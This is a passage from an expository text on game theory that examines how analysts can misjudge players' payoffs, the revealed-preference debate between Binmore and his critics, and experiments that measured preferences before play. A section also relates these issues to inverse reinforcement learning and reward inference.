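The amount *X* was 80 in the symmetric version and 320 or 44 in the others. Suppose the players care only about their own money and are risk-neutral. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row gets *Xq* + 40(1 − *q*) on average from Top and 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*) from Bottom, so he is indifferent when *q* = 40/*X*. Column's amounts are the same in all three versions, and she is indifferent only if Row plays Top half the time. In equilibrium, then, changing Row's payoff *X* should change how often Column plays Left but not how often Row plays Top.

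| *X* | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The subjects playing Column came fairly close to the prediction, but those playing Row did so only in the symmetric version. Nearly all the Row players chose Top when it might pay 320, and hardly any did when it could pay at most 44.

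Risk aversion can't reconcile the equilibrium prediction with Row's choices if both players are selfish. Row may well have disliked risk, in which case the money amounts were not Row's true payoffs, but correcting them would change only Column's predicted mixture. Column's attitude to risk makes no difference, because she can receive only 40 or 80, and any payoffs that rank 80 above 40 give the same prediction.

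Concern for the other player explains the choices better, but only in one version of the game. If Column values Row's money at about 0.138 times her own, the equilibrium prediction for Top when *X* is 320 rises to 96%, the share Goeree and Holt observed. A small error about Column's objective would then explain a large error in the prediction of Row's behaviour. But the same weight predicts 47% for Top when *X* is 44, and only 8% of subjects chose it. To explain that 8%, Column would have to value Row's money at about 0.92 times her own. Left would then be dominant for her when *X* is 320, but only 16% of subjects in Column's role chose it.

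The solution concept may be wrong, rather than the payoffs. Goeree and Holt (1999) argue in *Stochastic game theory* that relaxing the assumptions of perfect rationality and perfect foresight greatly improves explanations of behaviour in games. In a quantal response equilibrium, players are more likely to choose better strategies but sometimes choose worse ones, and each allows for the others' mistakes. Raising what Row can win from Top then makes Row more likely to choose it, as happened in the experiment. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) find in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* that a quantal response model with risk aversion explains data from a variety of these games very well. Their estimates of risk aversion are stable across games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices.

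That suggests the analyst would need to correct both the payoffs and the solution concept. The original experiments can't separate the two errors, because Goeree and Holt controlled the money but not how much the subjects valued it. The experiments do show that a failed prediction is not enough to establish that the payoffs are wrong. Because each subject played only once, they don't show how people would play after learning how others play.

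*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) proves that if no payoff is off by more than ε, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the predicted mixed equilibrium. The predicted strategies may still be far from the correct ones. According to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023), strategies can be far from every exact equilibrium even when players have almost nothing to gain by deviating.

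Errors about what other people are doing can also change the prediction. Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, study large populations in which payoffs depend on the share of people choosing each strategy. They hold the payoff rule fixed and suppose that the analyst has these shares slightly wrong. When payoffs are linear in the shares, mixed equilibria are generally not robust to such errors. Apart from some boundary cases, the only robust equilibria are strict ones, in which nobody randomises and anyone who deviates gets a lower payoff.

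### When the players are unsure of the payoffs

The margin rule assumes that the players know their payoffs and only the analyst is mistaken about them. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that slight doubts among the players about the payoffs can affect the prediction more than much larger errors by the analyst.

In the leading example of *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), two players each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets *t* if the other also invests and *t* − 1 if not, while a player who doesn't invest gets 0. Suppose both players know *t*. If *t* is above 1, investing is dominant, and if it is below 0, not investing is dominant. Between 0 and 1, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

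Now suppose that each player sees only a private signal (the player's type, in Harsanyi's sense), equal to *t* plus a small, normally distributed error. The errors are independent, and before seeing a signal the players consider every value of *t* equally likely. Suppose each invests only if the signal is above some cutoff *k*. A player whose signal is exactly *k* thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's signal is above *k* and the other will invest. The expected payoff from investing is then *k* − 1/2. Since a player at the cutoff must be indifferent between investing and not investing, *k* has to be 1/2.

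We can reach the same cutoff without assuming that the players use one. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. A player with a signal below 0 won't invest, because the expected payoff from investing is negative even if the other player is sure to invest. Knowing this, a player with a signal just above 0 thinks there is nearly a 50% chance that the other won't invest, which is too high to make investing worthwhile. Calculating this chance for higher signals rules out investing on any signal below about 0.15. Once both players know that, the same reasoning rules it out below about 0.25, then 0.31, and so on towards 1/2. The argument also works down to 1/2 from signals above 1, where investing is dominant. Smaller errors make the steps shorter, but both sequences still end at 1/2.

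Suppose *t* is 0.4 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. Both players will almost certainly see signals below 1/2 and not invest. If they had known *t*, both investing would have been an equilibrium, and a player who deviated alone would have lost 0.4. By the margin rule, it would have remained an equilibrium even if the analyst had been wrong about every payoff by almost 0.2. Much smaller private errors are enough to eliminate it.

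The two results are consistent because the margin rule compares games in which the players know the payoffs and know that the others know them. With private signals, a player who sees 0.4 is nearly certain that *t* is close to 0.4. He is less certain about what the other player thinks he saw, and even less certain about what she thinks he thinks she saw. After enough of these steps, they have to allow for a player whose signal is below 0 and who would never invest.

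Carlsson and van Damme prove that in games with two players and two strategies each, as the noise vanishes, the players conform to risk dominance, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed. In a symmetric game with two equilibria like this one, risk dominance selects the action that is better when the other player is equally likely to choose either. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 100, 99 and 1, that action is hunting hares. The inequality-averse players who needed a better than 8/9 chance of cooperation would both defect.

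*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites Heinemann and colleagues (2009), among others, as strong experimental support for this way of selecting an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the result to games with any number of players and actions in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. A single strategy profile still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one survives may depend on fine details of the noise distribution. An analyst would then have to know how the players' errors arise, even if the errors are negligible.

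Other researchers look for equilibria that are safe against every slight doubt of this kind. Morris and Shin describe a test that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris devised in 1997. An equilibrium passes if every game where the payoffs are very probably the ones the analyst wrote down has an equilibrium in which the players almost always play the original one. Kajii and Morris constructed a game whose only equilibrium fails this test even though it is strict, meaning that its margin is positive.

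Mutual defection between selfish players does pass, because defecting is dominant. Mutual defection between the inequality-averse players also passes, by another of Kajii and Morris's results. In a two-player game, each player will stick to an equilibrium if they believe with at least some minimum probability that the other will too. The equilibrium passes if the two minimums add up to no more than 1. Each minimum is 1/9 for mutual defection but 8/9 for mutual cooperation, so this result doesn't show that mutual cooperation passes.

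Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, extend the test to models in which the players are already uncertain and the analyst knows their beliefs only approximately. They show that some equilibria are robust in this sense and, in one numerical example, recover the selection made by a global game even though no player ever has a dominant action. In their opening example, two players gain by choosing the same action in one state of the world and different actions in another. The players consider the states equally likely, so every combination of actions is worth 1/2 to each on average, and the analyst's model has infinitely many equilibria. Morris and Ui then add a third state with a tiny probability, in which one player has a dominant action, and give the players private information that reveals almost nothing about which of the original states has occurred. The new game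 has a single equilibrium, in which the players always choose the right combination of actions in both original states, and no equilibrium of the analyst's model produces that behaviour.

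## Whether payoffs can be read from behaviour

An analyst can infer people's payoffs from what they choose instead of guessing at their feelings. Economists have long found this attractive because they can observe choices but not preferences. Binmore takes the idea furthest, since he thinks payoffs are simply a record of choices, which would leave the analyst nothing to guess.

### Binmore's definition

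Binmore sets the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma one player at a time, according to what that player would do if he knew the other's choice. If Row would defect knowing that Column was going to cooperate, the analyst gives him a larger payoff for defecting alone than for mutual cooperation. If he would also defect knowing that Column was going to defect, the analyst gives him a larger payoff for mutual defection than for cooperating alone. Since Row would defect in both cases, Binmore concludes that a consistent Row will defect whatever he guesses Column will do.

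On this account, defecting has the higher payoff because Row would defect, so someone who cooperates was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore calls the reverse claim, that Row defects because defecting has the higher payoff, the causal utility fallacy. Because the definition derives payoffs from choices, they automatically reflect every motive that affects a choice.

Lehtinen agrees that players in a real Prisoner's Dilemma should defect, but rejects Binmore's reason. He distinguishes two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that players defect because their payoffs for defecting are higher and they maximise their payoffs. The second is that their payoffs for defecting are higher because they defect. He accepts only the first, which doesn't depend on revealed preference. Defecting is dominant, so anyone who maximises expected payoff will defect, whatever they expect the other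 player to do.

### Choices that players never make

One of Lehtinen's two objections to defining payoffs by play is that if a game describes a situation correctly, an observer sees only equilibrium play. Two selfish people facing the dollar table both defect every time, so the observer never sees what Row would do against a cooperator. But the table must also include payoffs for the cells where the other player cooperates.

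His other objection is that players never choose among all the outcomes. In his example, player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then picks one of the two outcomes on that side.

| Outcome | Available after | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 2 | 4 |
| D | Left | 0 | 3 |
| B | Right | 3 | 2 |
| C | Right | 0 | 3 |

Player 2 would pick A after left and C after right, so player 1 goes left and gets a payoff of 2. An observer who took this as a choice of A over B would get the ranking backwards, because B is player 1's favourite outcome. He went left only because player 2 wouldn't have picked B after right. Player 2 never faces a choice between A and B.

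Lehtinen takes a more extreme case from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she accepts or refuses. He likes acceptance best and refusal least. No choice of his can reveal that he prefers acceptance to refusal, because Elizabeth chooses between them. An experimenter couldn't solve this by letting Darcy choose instead, because an acceptance he chose himself would not be Elizabeth's.

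Binmore can reply that his questions were about what Row *would* do if he knew Column's choice, not about actual play. Lehtinen finds this reading more plausible, but Row doesn't know Column's choice when he plays, so the questions concern a different situation from the game. If the analysis may draw on choices that Row doesn't face, we could equally ask whether he would pick mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and he would. Lehtinen also quotes Hausman's complaint that moving from actual to hypothetical choices abandons the empiricist ideal of relying only on what is observable. That ideal was the main reason for defining payoffs by choices.

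Asking the questions separately can also change the answers. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe a player who picks one of two outcomes in revenge for the other player's earlier move. If an experimenter offered her the same two outcomes with no earlier move to avenge, she might pick the other outcome. The experimenter could describe the first outcome as "with revenge", but only after learning that she wanted revenge.

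In a simpler example from Sen, a guest refuses an apple when it is the last one in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Her preference between an apple and no apple seems to reverse. Binmore replies that taking the last apple is a different outcome, because it is rude, and that her choices are consistent once the analyst describes them properly. Lehtinen doesn't dispute this description, but argues that nobody could arrive at it from the choices without knowing something about etiquette.

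Choices can mislead even when they look consistent. Lehtinen imagines a traveller who loathes milk and would always refuse it at home, but who drinks two glasses because his hosts would be offended if he drank less. The next time they offer it, he can manage only one. An analyst who records only "milk" or "no milk" sees him take milk both times and has no reason to look further.

### Preferences and beliefs

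Hausman's main objection is that preferences explain choices only together with beliefs. Suppose a stag hunter abandons the stag for a hare. She may prefer hares, or she may prefer a shared stag, with the payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 given earlier, but think her partner is less than 50% likely to stay. She would make the same choice in either case, even though the preferences are opposite.

According to Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, one of Hausman's arguments is that if payoffs recorded how people choose given what others choose, they would already include the influence of belief, and belief would have no further role in game theory. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear. He thinks its defenders mistook the reasonable demand that theories be testable for a ban on mentioning subjective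 states.

An analyst can still learn about preferences from choices. If the hunter is certain that her partner will stay with the stag and she still goes after a hare, we can infer that she prefers the hare. Lehtinen (2013) argues in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* that choices are reliable information about preferences, in Hausman's sense, when the analyst knows the person's beliefs and constraints reasonably well.

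Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two versions of the revealed-preference approach. In the epistemological version, choices are evidence for preferences. In the ontological version, which they attribute to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, preferences are just patterns of choice. They reject the ontological version, arguing that it confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject, as if archaeologists' theories were about the pots and pans they dig up rather than how people lived. They also see no reason to restrict the evidence to choices, since verbal reports and physiological measurements might help.

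Much of Binmore's position survives. The analyst still has to put every motive into the payoffs and keep them fixed during the analysis, but needn't adopt any particular psychological theory. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen suggest reading payoffs as dispositions to choose, which keeps payoffs linked to behaviour without claiming that anyone has observed all the relevant choices. Hausman agrees with Binmore that people who cooperate in what looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma are either playing a different game or irrational.

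By Binmore's definition, a person who cooperates cannot have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the person may have those payoffs and be making a mistake, by the usual standard. A third possibility may be that the person is acting from commitment, which Sen thinks can lead people to act against their preferences. His example is lowering his window shade on a plane so that a fellow passenger could play a silly computer game. Hausman replies that Sen, who accepts the norms of courtesy, preferred to lower it. Lehtinen finds this unconvincing and points out that an analyst might put commitment into the solution concept instead of the payoffs. Sen's payoffs would then favour leaving the shade up, but his rule for choosing would not be to maximise them. Lehtinen admits that such a rule would be hard to formalise. Still, the same act can fit two accounts that attribute different preferences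 to Sen.

### The charge of emptiness

If analysts can adjust payoffs after seeing what people do, they can rationalise any play. They can give each player a payoff of 1 for the strategy that player used and 0 for every other, whatever the other players do, which makes the observed strategies dominant. Binmore made the same complaint about other people's work. In a passage that Lehtinen quotes, he refuses to defend backward induction by revealed preference, because any behaviour in a finite game of perfect information would fit if the analyst could "fill in the payoffs after the event". Lehtinen reasonably asks why the method should then be acceptable for dominant strategies.

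Fixing the payoffs doesn't fully answer the charge, because an analyst can also adjust the strategies. Menezes and Quiggin (2007), in *Can game theory be saved?*, argue that any individually rational outcome, meaning one that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure alone, is a Nash equilibrium of some suitably chosen game. They draw on Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer's result about markets with a few large firms. If each firm's strategy can be any schedule of how much to supply at each price, every market outcome in which no firm makes a loss is an equilibrium.

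Their example is an election with two candidates. Winning is worth 1 to each, and a candidate's chance of winning equals their share of total campaign spending. Each candidate tries to maximise their chance of winning minus the money they spend. If the candidates choose how much to spend, each spends 1/4 in equilibrium.

Now suppose that the money buys influence, and that the price of a unit equals the total quantity that the candidates buy. If the candidates choose quantities, candidate 1 maximises

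*q*₁/(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*₁(*q*₁ + *q*₂)

In the symmetric equilibrium, each player buys 1/(2√3) units at a price of 1/√3, and so spends 1/6. If they instead compete by bidding prices for influence, they drive the price up to 1. Each then spends 1/2, so together they spend the full value of the prize.

| What each candidate chooses | Spending per candidate | Payoff per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of influence | 1/6 | 1/3 |
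| Amount of money | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Price offered for influence | 1/2 | 0 |

The candidates want the same thing in all three versions. When Menezes and Quiggin let a first mover commit to matching some proportion of whatever the other candidate spends, they even find equilibria in which one candidate runs unopposed. An analyst who already knows an election's result can therefore choose the version that fits it.

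Each game still makes a prediction that could be wrong. For example, the version in which candidates choose an amount of money predicts that each will spend 1/4. The problem is that many games are available and the analyst has no independent reason for picking one. Menezes and Quiggin suggest looking for such reasons in the institutions. The rules of a sealed-bid auction, for instance, specify what a bidder can do, so the analyst doesn't have to invent the strategies.

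Guala (2005), in *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?*, rejects the charge of emptiness for a different reason. He argues that analysts can't absorb every anomaly by refining the players' preferences, and that experiments have refuted game theory, which would be impossible if it were a tautology. In his view, the refutation came in about 2000, when experimenters finally designed adequate tests, and not from the experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma and ultimatum bargaining that people usually cite.

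Binmore's own argument about Row shows that expected utility does exclude some behaviour. Let *d*₁ be what Row gains by defecting if Column cooperates, and *d*₀ what he gains by defecting if she defects. If he thinks she will cooperate with probability *p*, his expected gain from defecting is *pd*₁ + (1 − *p*)*d*₀. If *d*₁ and *d*₀ are both positive, so is the expected gain. So no payoffs for the four outcomes can describe someone who defects when he knows Column has cooperated, defects when he knows she has defected, and strictly prefers to cooperate when he doesn't know which she has done.

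The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found people who chose this way in an experiment published in 1992. Students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Since 37 is more than 3 and 16 together, some students must have defected in both informed cases and cooperated in the uninformed one. An analyst could say that cooperating without knowing the other player's choice is a different outcome from cooperating after learning it, much as Binmore distinguished the last apple from other apples. But we know from other evidence that taking the last apple is rude, and without similar evidence about the students, the new description would explain only the result that prompted it.

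### Settling payoffs before the test

The remedy is to set the payoffs using independent evidence and then use them to predict new choices. Suppose Row cooperates in the dollar table, and the analyst infers that he values Column's dollars at more than half his own. The analyst can then predict that Row will also cooperate if it still costs him $1 but brings her $3 instead of $2, since her $3 is worth more than $1.50 to him. If he defects, the inferred payoff function was wrong or he isn't maximising it.

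Binmore also requires that payoffs inferred from behaviour predict later behaviour. He objects to explaining first-time cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by a concern for others, because behaviour changes markedly as people gain experience. A payoff function that fits beginners would fail to predict how the same people play later. Lehtinen accepts this test, but notes that it doesn't depend on a revealed-preference definition of payoffs. He also warns against using the same data twice. If people in a bargaining experiment don't do what the theory predicts for selfish players, a researcher can assume that the solution concept is right and infer their preferences from the deviation, but can't then use the same play to test the solution concept.

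Weibull wants experiments that could falsify the claim that people play an equilibrium, and some experimenters have responded by measuring preferences before play. But these measurements can also be wrong. When a prediction rests on several hypotheses, its failure doesn't show which of them is false, a difficulty philosophers call Duhem's problem. Guala (2000), in *Artefacts in experimental economics*, finds that experimental economists deal with it by testing new predictions derived from the competing hypotheses, or by checking whether techniques based on different theories give the same answer.

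One of the techniques he discusses is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a standard way of measuring what something is worth to a person. The owner of an object names the lowest price at which she would sell it, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price; otherwise she keeps the object. Her price affects whether she sells but not how much she is paid if she does, so she should name exactly what the object is worth to her.

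In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), Timothy Cason and Charles Plott tested the mechanism on an object whose value they knew. They gave each subject a card that the experimenters would redeem for $2. The card had no sentimental value, so the right price to name was $2. Fewer than one subject in five named a price within a few cents of that on the first attempt. More did so on the second, but still only a minority.

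Many of the subjects who answered wrongly seem to have thought that they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale. For someone who believes this, it is sensible to name more than the card is worth to her. Suppose the drawn price is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $6. A subject who thinks she will receive her own price *b* expects to gain *b* − 2 with probability (6 − *b*)/6, so the best price to name is $4. Her preferences are ordinary and her mistake is about the game form, but an analyst who assumed that she understood the rules would conclude that a $2 card was worth $4 to her. He might explain this by saying that people come to value what they own.

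Cason and Plott could recognise the mistake only because they had set the card's value themselves. If they had used a mug, a price of $4 would have looked like a preference.

### Inferring a reward function

Researchers in machine learning face a formal version of the same problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher starts with the policy, usually by watching a person or machine do a task, and infers a reward function that would explain it. The researcher might want to predict what the demonstrator will do elsewhere, or to build a machine that pursues the same goal.

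In the standard setting, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a* and moves to a state *s*′ with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. It then receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 is worth γ if it comes one step later and γ² if two. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted total.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal, just as every strategy is optimal in the game where neither player cares what happens. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as it does with payoffs.

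Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described it in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward with

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Optimal behaviour stays the same. To see why, add up the extra terms along any path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, discounting each one:

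[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) cancels with −γΦ(*s*₁), γ²Φ(*s*₂) with −γ²Φ(*s*₂), and so on. So long as the potentials are bounded, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Adding to Row's payoffs an amount that depends only on Column's choice was harmless for the same reason.

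Suppose a robot can be in the hall or the kitchen, its reward is zero everywhere, and γ is 0.9. The kitchen has a potential of 10 and the hall has a potential of 0. Under the new reward function, the robot gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the kitchen, 9 − 10 = −1 for each step it stays there and −10 for leaving. The robot has no more reason to enter the kitchen than before, although the reward for entering makes it look as if it badly wants to, because the later penalties cancel that reward. If it starts in the hall, enters the kitchen and stays, the discounted total is 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. If it enters and leaves on the next step, the total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

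The ambiguity is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same. If the researcher trains a less patient robot on the second reward function, with a γ of 0.5, going into the kitchen and staying is worth 9 − (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 8. Both reward functions fitted the first robot's behaviour perfectly, but the new robot will head for the kitchen, while one trained on the original reward would have no preference.

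### Goals and decision rules

So far the demonstrator has been optimal, but people make mistakes, and a researcher who wants to know what they value has to allow for that. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns reward functions into policies. The researcher sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so the researcher can't learn anything about the reward from behaviour without assumptions about the planner.

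Suppose Ann and Beth both eat a slice of cake whenever someone offers them one in the evening. The cake is worth 3 to each of them at the time. The effect on their diets the next day is worth −2 to Ann and −5 to Beth. When choosing, Ann gives that effect its full weight, but Beth gives anything that comes later only half its weight.

| | Pleasure tonight | Cost tomorrow | Weight on later effects | Sum when choosing | True balance |
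|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| **Beth** | 3 | 5 | 1/2 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | −2 |

Both sums are positive, so both women eat the cake. But a friend who hid it would leave Ann worse off and Beth better off.

Asking Ann and Beth today whether to order cake for tomorrow evening can tell them apart. Ann's sum is still 1, so she orders it. For Beth, the pleasure and the cost now both come later, so she halves both, gets −1 and declines. This test works only if Ann and Beth are the only candidates. A third person, Cath, gives later effects their full weight but likes cake mainly when it is a surprise. A slice tonight is worth 3 to her and a slice ordered in advance is worth 1, with a cost of 2 either way. She eats tonight's cake and declines to order tomorrow's, exactly as Beth does, but hiding tonight's cake would make her worse off.

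Observing more choices might distinguish Beth from Cath, but some pairs of people would make the same choices every time. A person who wants *u* and always picks the best option by that standard behaves just like one who wants the opposite, −*u*, and always picks the worst option by −*u*. Nobody believes the second person exists, which suggests that preferring simple explanations might solve the problem.

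Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't identify the person's goals. Each explanation pairs a goal with a planner, which turns the goal into actions. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce the pair, some absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. One is a perfect planner whose only goal is to do exactly what the person does. Another reverses that goal and gives it to a planner that always acts as badly as possible by its own goal. The true account of a human being, with all our biases, is probably more complicated than either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the researcher needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observed behaviour will supply them.

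The result rules out inferring payoffs from behaviour alone. It leaves open how much we could infer with a few reasonable assumptions, and we often do work out what our friends want. But the assumptions have to be fairly accurate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how far a demonstrator can depart from the researcher's model before the inferred reward leads to the wrong behaviour.

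Some errors about how a demonstrator chooses actions are harmless. In Boltzmann rationality, a common model, the demonstrator takes an action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power β*Q*, where *Q* is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. The logarithm of the odds between two actions is β times the difference in their values. A researcher who assumes a β of 2 when it is really 1 will infer differences that are all half their true size, so the ranking of policies does not change.

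Errors about the discount factor, or about where actions lead, can distort the inferred payoffs. Someone who assumed that Beth was as far-sighted as Ann would infer from her eating the cake that it lowered her payoff the next day by less than 3, when it lowered it by 5. In a 2024 follow-up, Skalse and Abate found that a very mildly misspecified model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

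Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study reward functions that are accurate on average over the data they were learned from. If the average error is small enough for a given dataset, a policy trained on the learned reward will do well under the true one. But however small an error is fixed in advance, there are realistic datasets for which such a policy may do badly, because it reaches situations that the data rarely covered, where the learned reward can be badly wrong. Lehtinen's observer, who sees only equilibrium play, has the same difficulty with the cells that the players never reach.

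In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Patrick Forré (2025) consider a person who judges an AI system's behaviour without fully understanding it. The judgments reflect what the person believes the system did, so a researcher needs a model of those beliefs to learn the person's values. Lang and Forré work out how much ambiguity remains with such a model, and when it disappears. Beliefs matter in the same way for Hausman's stag hunter, because an observer can infer her preferences from her choice only by knowing what she expects her partner to do.

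Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that several reward functions will usually fit the evidence. They look for the choice that does best in the worst case across all of those rewards, rather than picking one reward arbitrarily. For the friend deciding whether to hide the cake, the candidate rewards would be those of Ann, Beth and Cath. Ann or Cath would lose 1 if the cake were hidden, and Beth would lose 2 if it were left out. If the friend can't find out which of them is coming to dinner, the cautious choice is to hide the cake.

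## Experiments that measured preferences before play

An experimenter can get independent evidence of the players' payoffs by asking about their preferences before they play, but for a long time few did. Weibull complains that experimenters took great care over the rules and the money but assumed what the players wanted, and then reported that people had violated Nash equilibrium.

### Five hypotheses in one prediction

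In Weibull's simplified bargaining protocol, the proposer can split $100 evenly, which the responder cannot reject, or ask for $90, which the responder can accept or reject. The usual prediction is that the proposer asks for $90 and the responder accepts, because this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium if both are selfish. Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand as a game of its own, including parts that play never reaches.

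Subgame perfection excludes empty threats. If a selfish responder threatened to reject the 90/10 split and the proposer believed her, his best response would be to offer the even split, and the two strategies would form a Nash equilibrium. But if he offered her $10 instead, she would do better to accept it, so the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect.

Weibull breaks the usual prediction into five hypotheses:

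1. The responder prefers an accepted 90/10 split to a rejected one.
2. The responder acts on her preferences.
3. The proposer knows both of these things, or thinks them likely enough.
4. The proposer prefers an accepted 90/10 split to an even one.
5. The proposer acts on his preferences and his knowledge.

If the responder rejects the offer, either she didn't prefer the $10 or she didn't act on her preference, so at least one of the five hypotheses is false. The rejection doesn't refute subgame perfection, because an analyst has to know the players' preferences to work out which strategies are subgame perfect.

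One observation can prove little, as the 36 games that fit this protocol show. In half of them, the responder would accept the 90/10 split. Whether she would accept or reject it, half of the proposer's possible rankings place the resulting outcome above the even split and half place it below. Subgame perfection therefore predicts the even split in 18 games, an accepted 90/10 split in nine and a rejected one in nine. It predicts a rejection only when the proposer would rather both players got nothing than share equally. Few people are likely to have that preference, so a proposer whose offer is rejected has probably misjudged the responder.

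Knowing people's preferences wouldn't make every prediction correct. Weibull thinks it fairly safe to assume that people act on their preferences in such a small protocol, but not in chess, where everyone wants to win and nobody knows the best move in every position. He also cites Johnson and colleagues (2000), who used software to show that many subjects in certain bargaining experiments didn't consider later decisions when making earlier ones.

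Asking people how they rank sums of money may not be enough either, because Falk and colleagues found that rejections depend on the proposer's alternatives. Based on their evidence, Weibull expects more responders to accept the 90/10 split if the proposer's only alternative was to keep the whole $100. The responder still gets $10, but the offer is then the kinder of the proposer's two options. An experimenter who asked a responder beforehand to compare $10 with nothing could record a preference for the $10 and then see her reject it in the game.

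### Showing players each other's rankings

In *Nash equilibrium play in preference games*, Rau compared predictions based on money with predictions based on preferences. His subjects ranked pairs of payments, one to themselves and one to somebody else, and then played two-player games in which each player had two strategies and the outcomes were those pairs. Rau could then write down each game as both a "monetary game" and a "preference game", and in several cases the two had different strategic properties. Subjects played an equilibrium of the preference game significantly more often than an equilibrium of the monetary game. Such a comparison has to allow for the number of equilibria, since people who chose at random would reach an equilibrium a quarter of the time in a game with one equilibrium cell and half the time in a game with two.

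*Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?* (Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau, 2017) describes a related experiment that provided some of Rau's data. In Heidelberg, 164 subjects ranked eight pairs of payments, such as €7 for each person or €8 for themselves and €3 for the other. Only 55% gave a ranking consistent with wanting as much money as possible for themselves. Each subject then played four games once, against different opponents and without learning the results. Half the subjects saw only their own ranking of the outcomes, and the others also saw their opponent's.

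The main test used 147 decisions in which the opponent, by their own ranking, had a dominant strategy and the subject did not. A subject who could see the opponent's ranking could therefore work out what the opponent should do and reply to it. Equilibrium play rose from about 29% among subjects who couldn't see the opponent's ranking to about 51% among those who could. *Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"* (Wolff, 2025) reports a smaller rise for a 2021 version of the study, from 42–47% to 51–52%.

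Players' ignorance of each other's preferences clearly mattered, but even those who knew them chose the equilibrium strategy only 51% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Those who didn't know them chose it 29% of the time, less often than chance, so they must have had some reason to avoid it. Brunner and colleagues found that subjects favoured strategies that might lead to their best outcome or couldn't lead to their worst, whether or not they saw the opponent's ranking.

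Subjects also sometimes chose badly by their own rankings, playing a strictly dominated strategy about a quarter of the time when they had one. They needed no information about the opponent to avoid this. Among subjects who never played a dominated strategy, seeing the opponent's ranking had a larger effect than in the full sample, raising equilibrium play from about 24% to about 55%.

These mistakes can make it sensible for other players to depart from equilibrium. The game that supplied the most decisions to the main test, 55 of the 147, had these payments, with Row's first:

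| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | €4, €4 | €8, €3 |
| **Down** | €3, €3 | €7, €7 |

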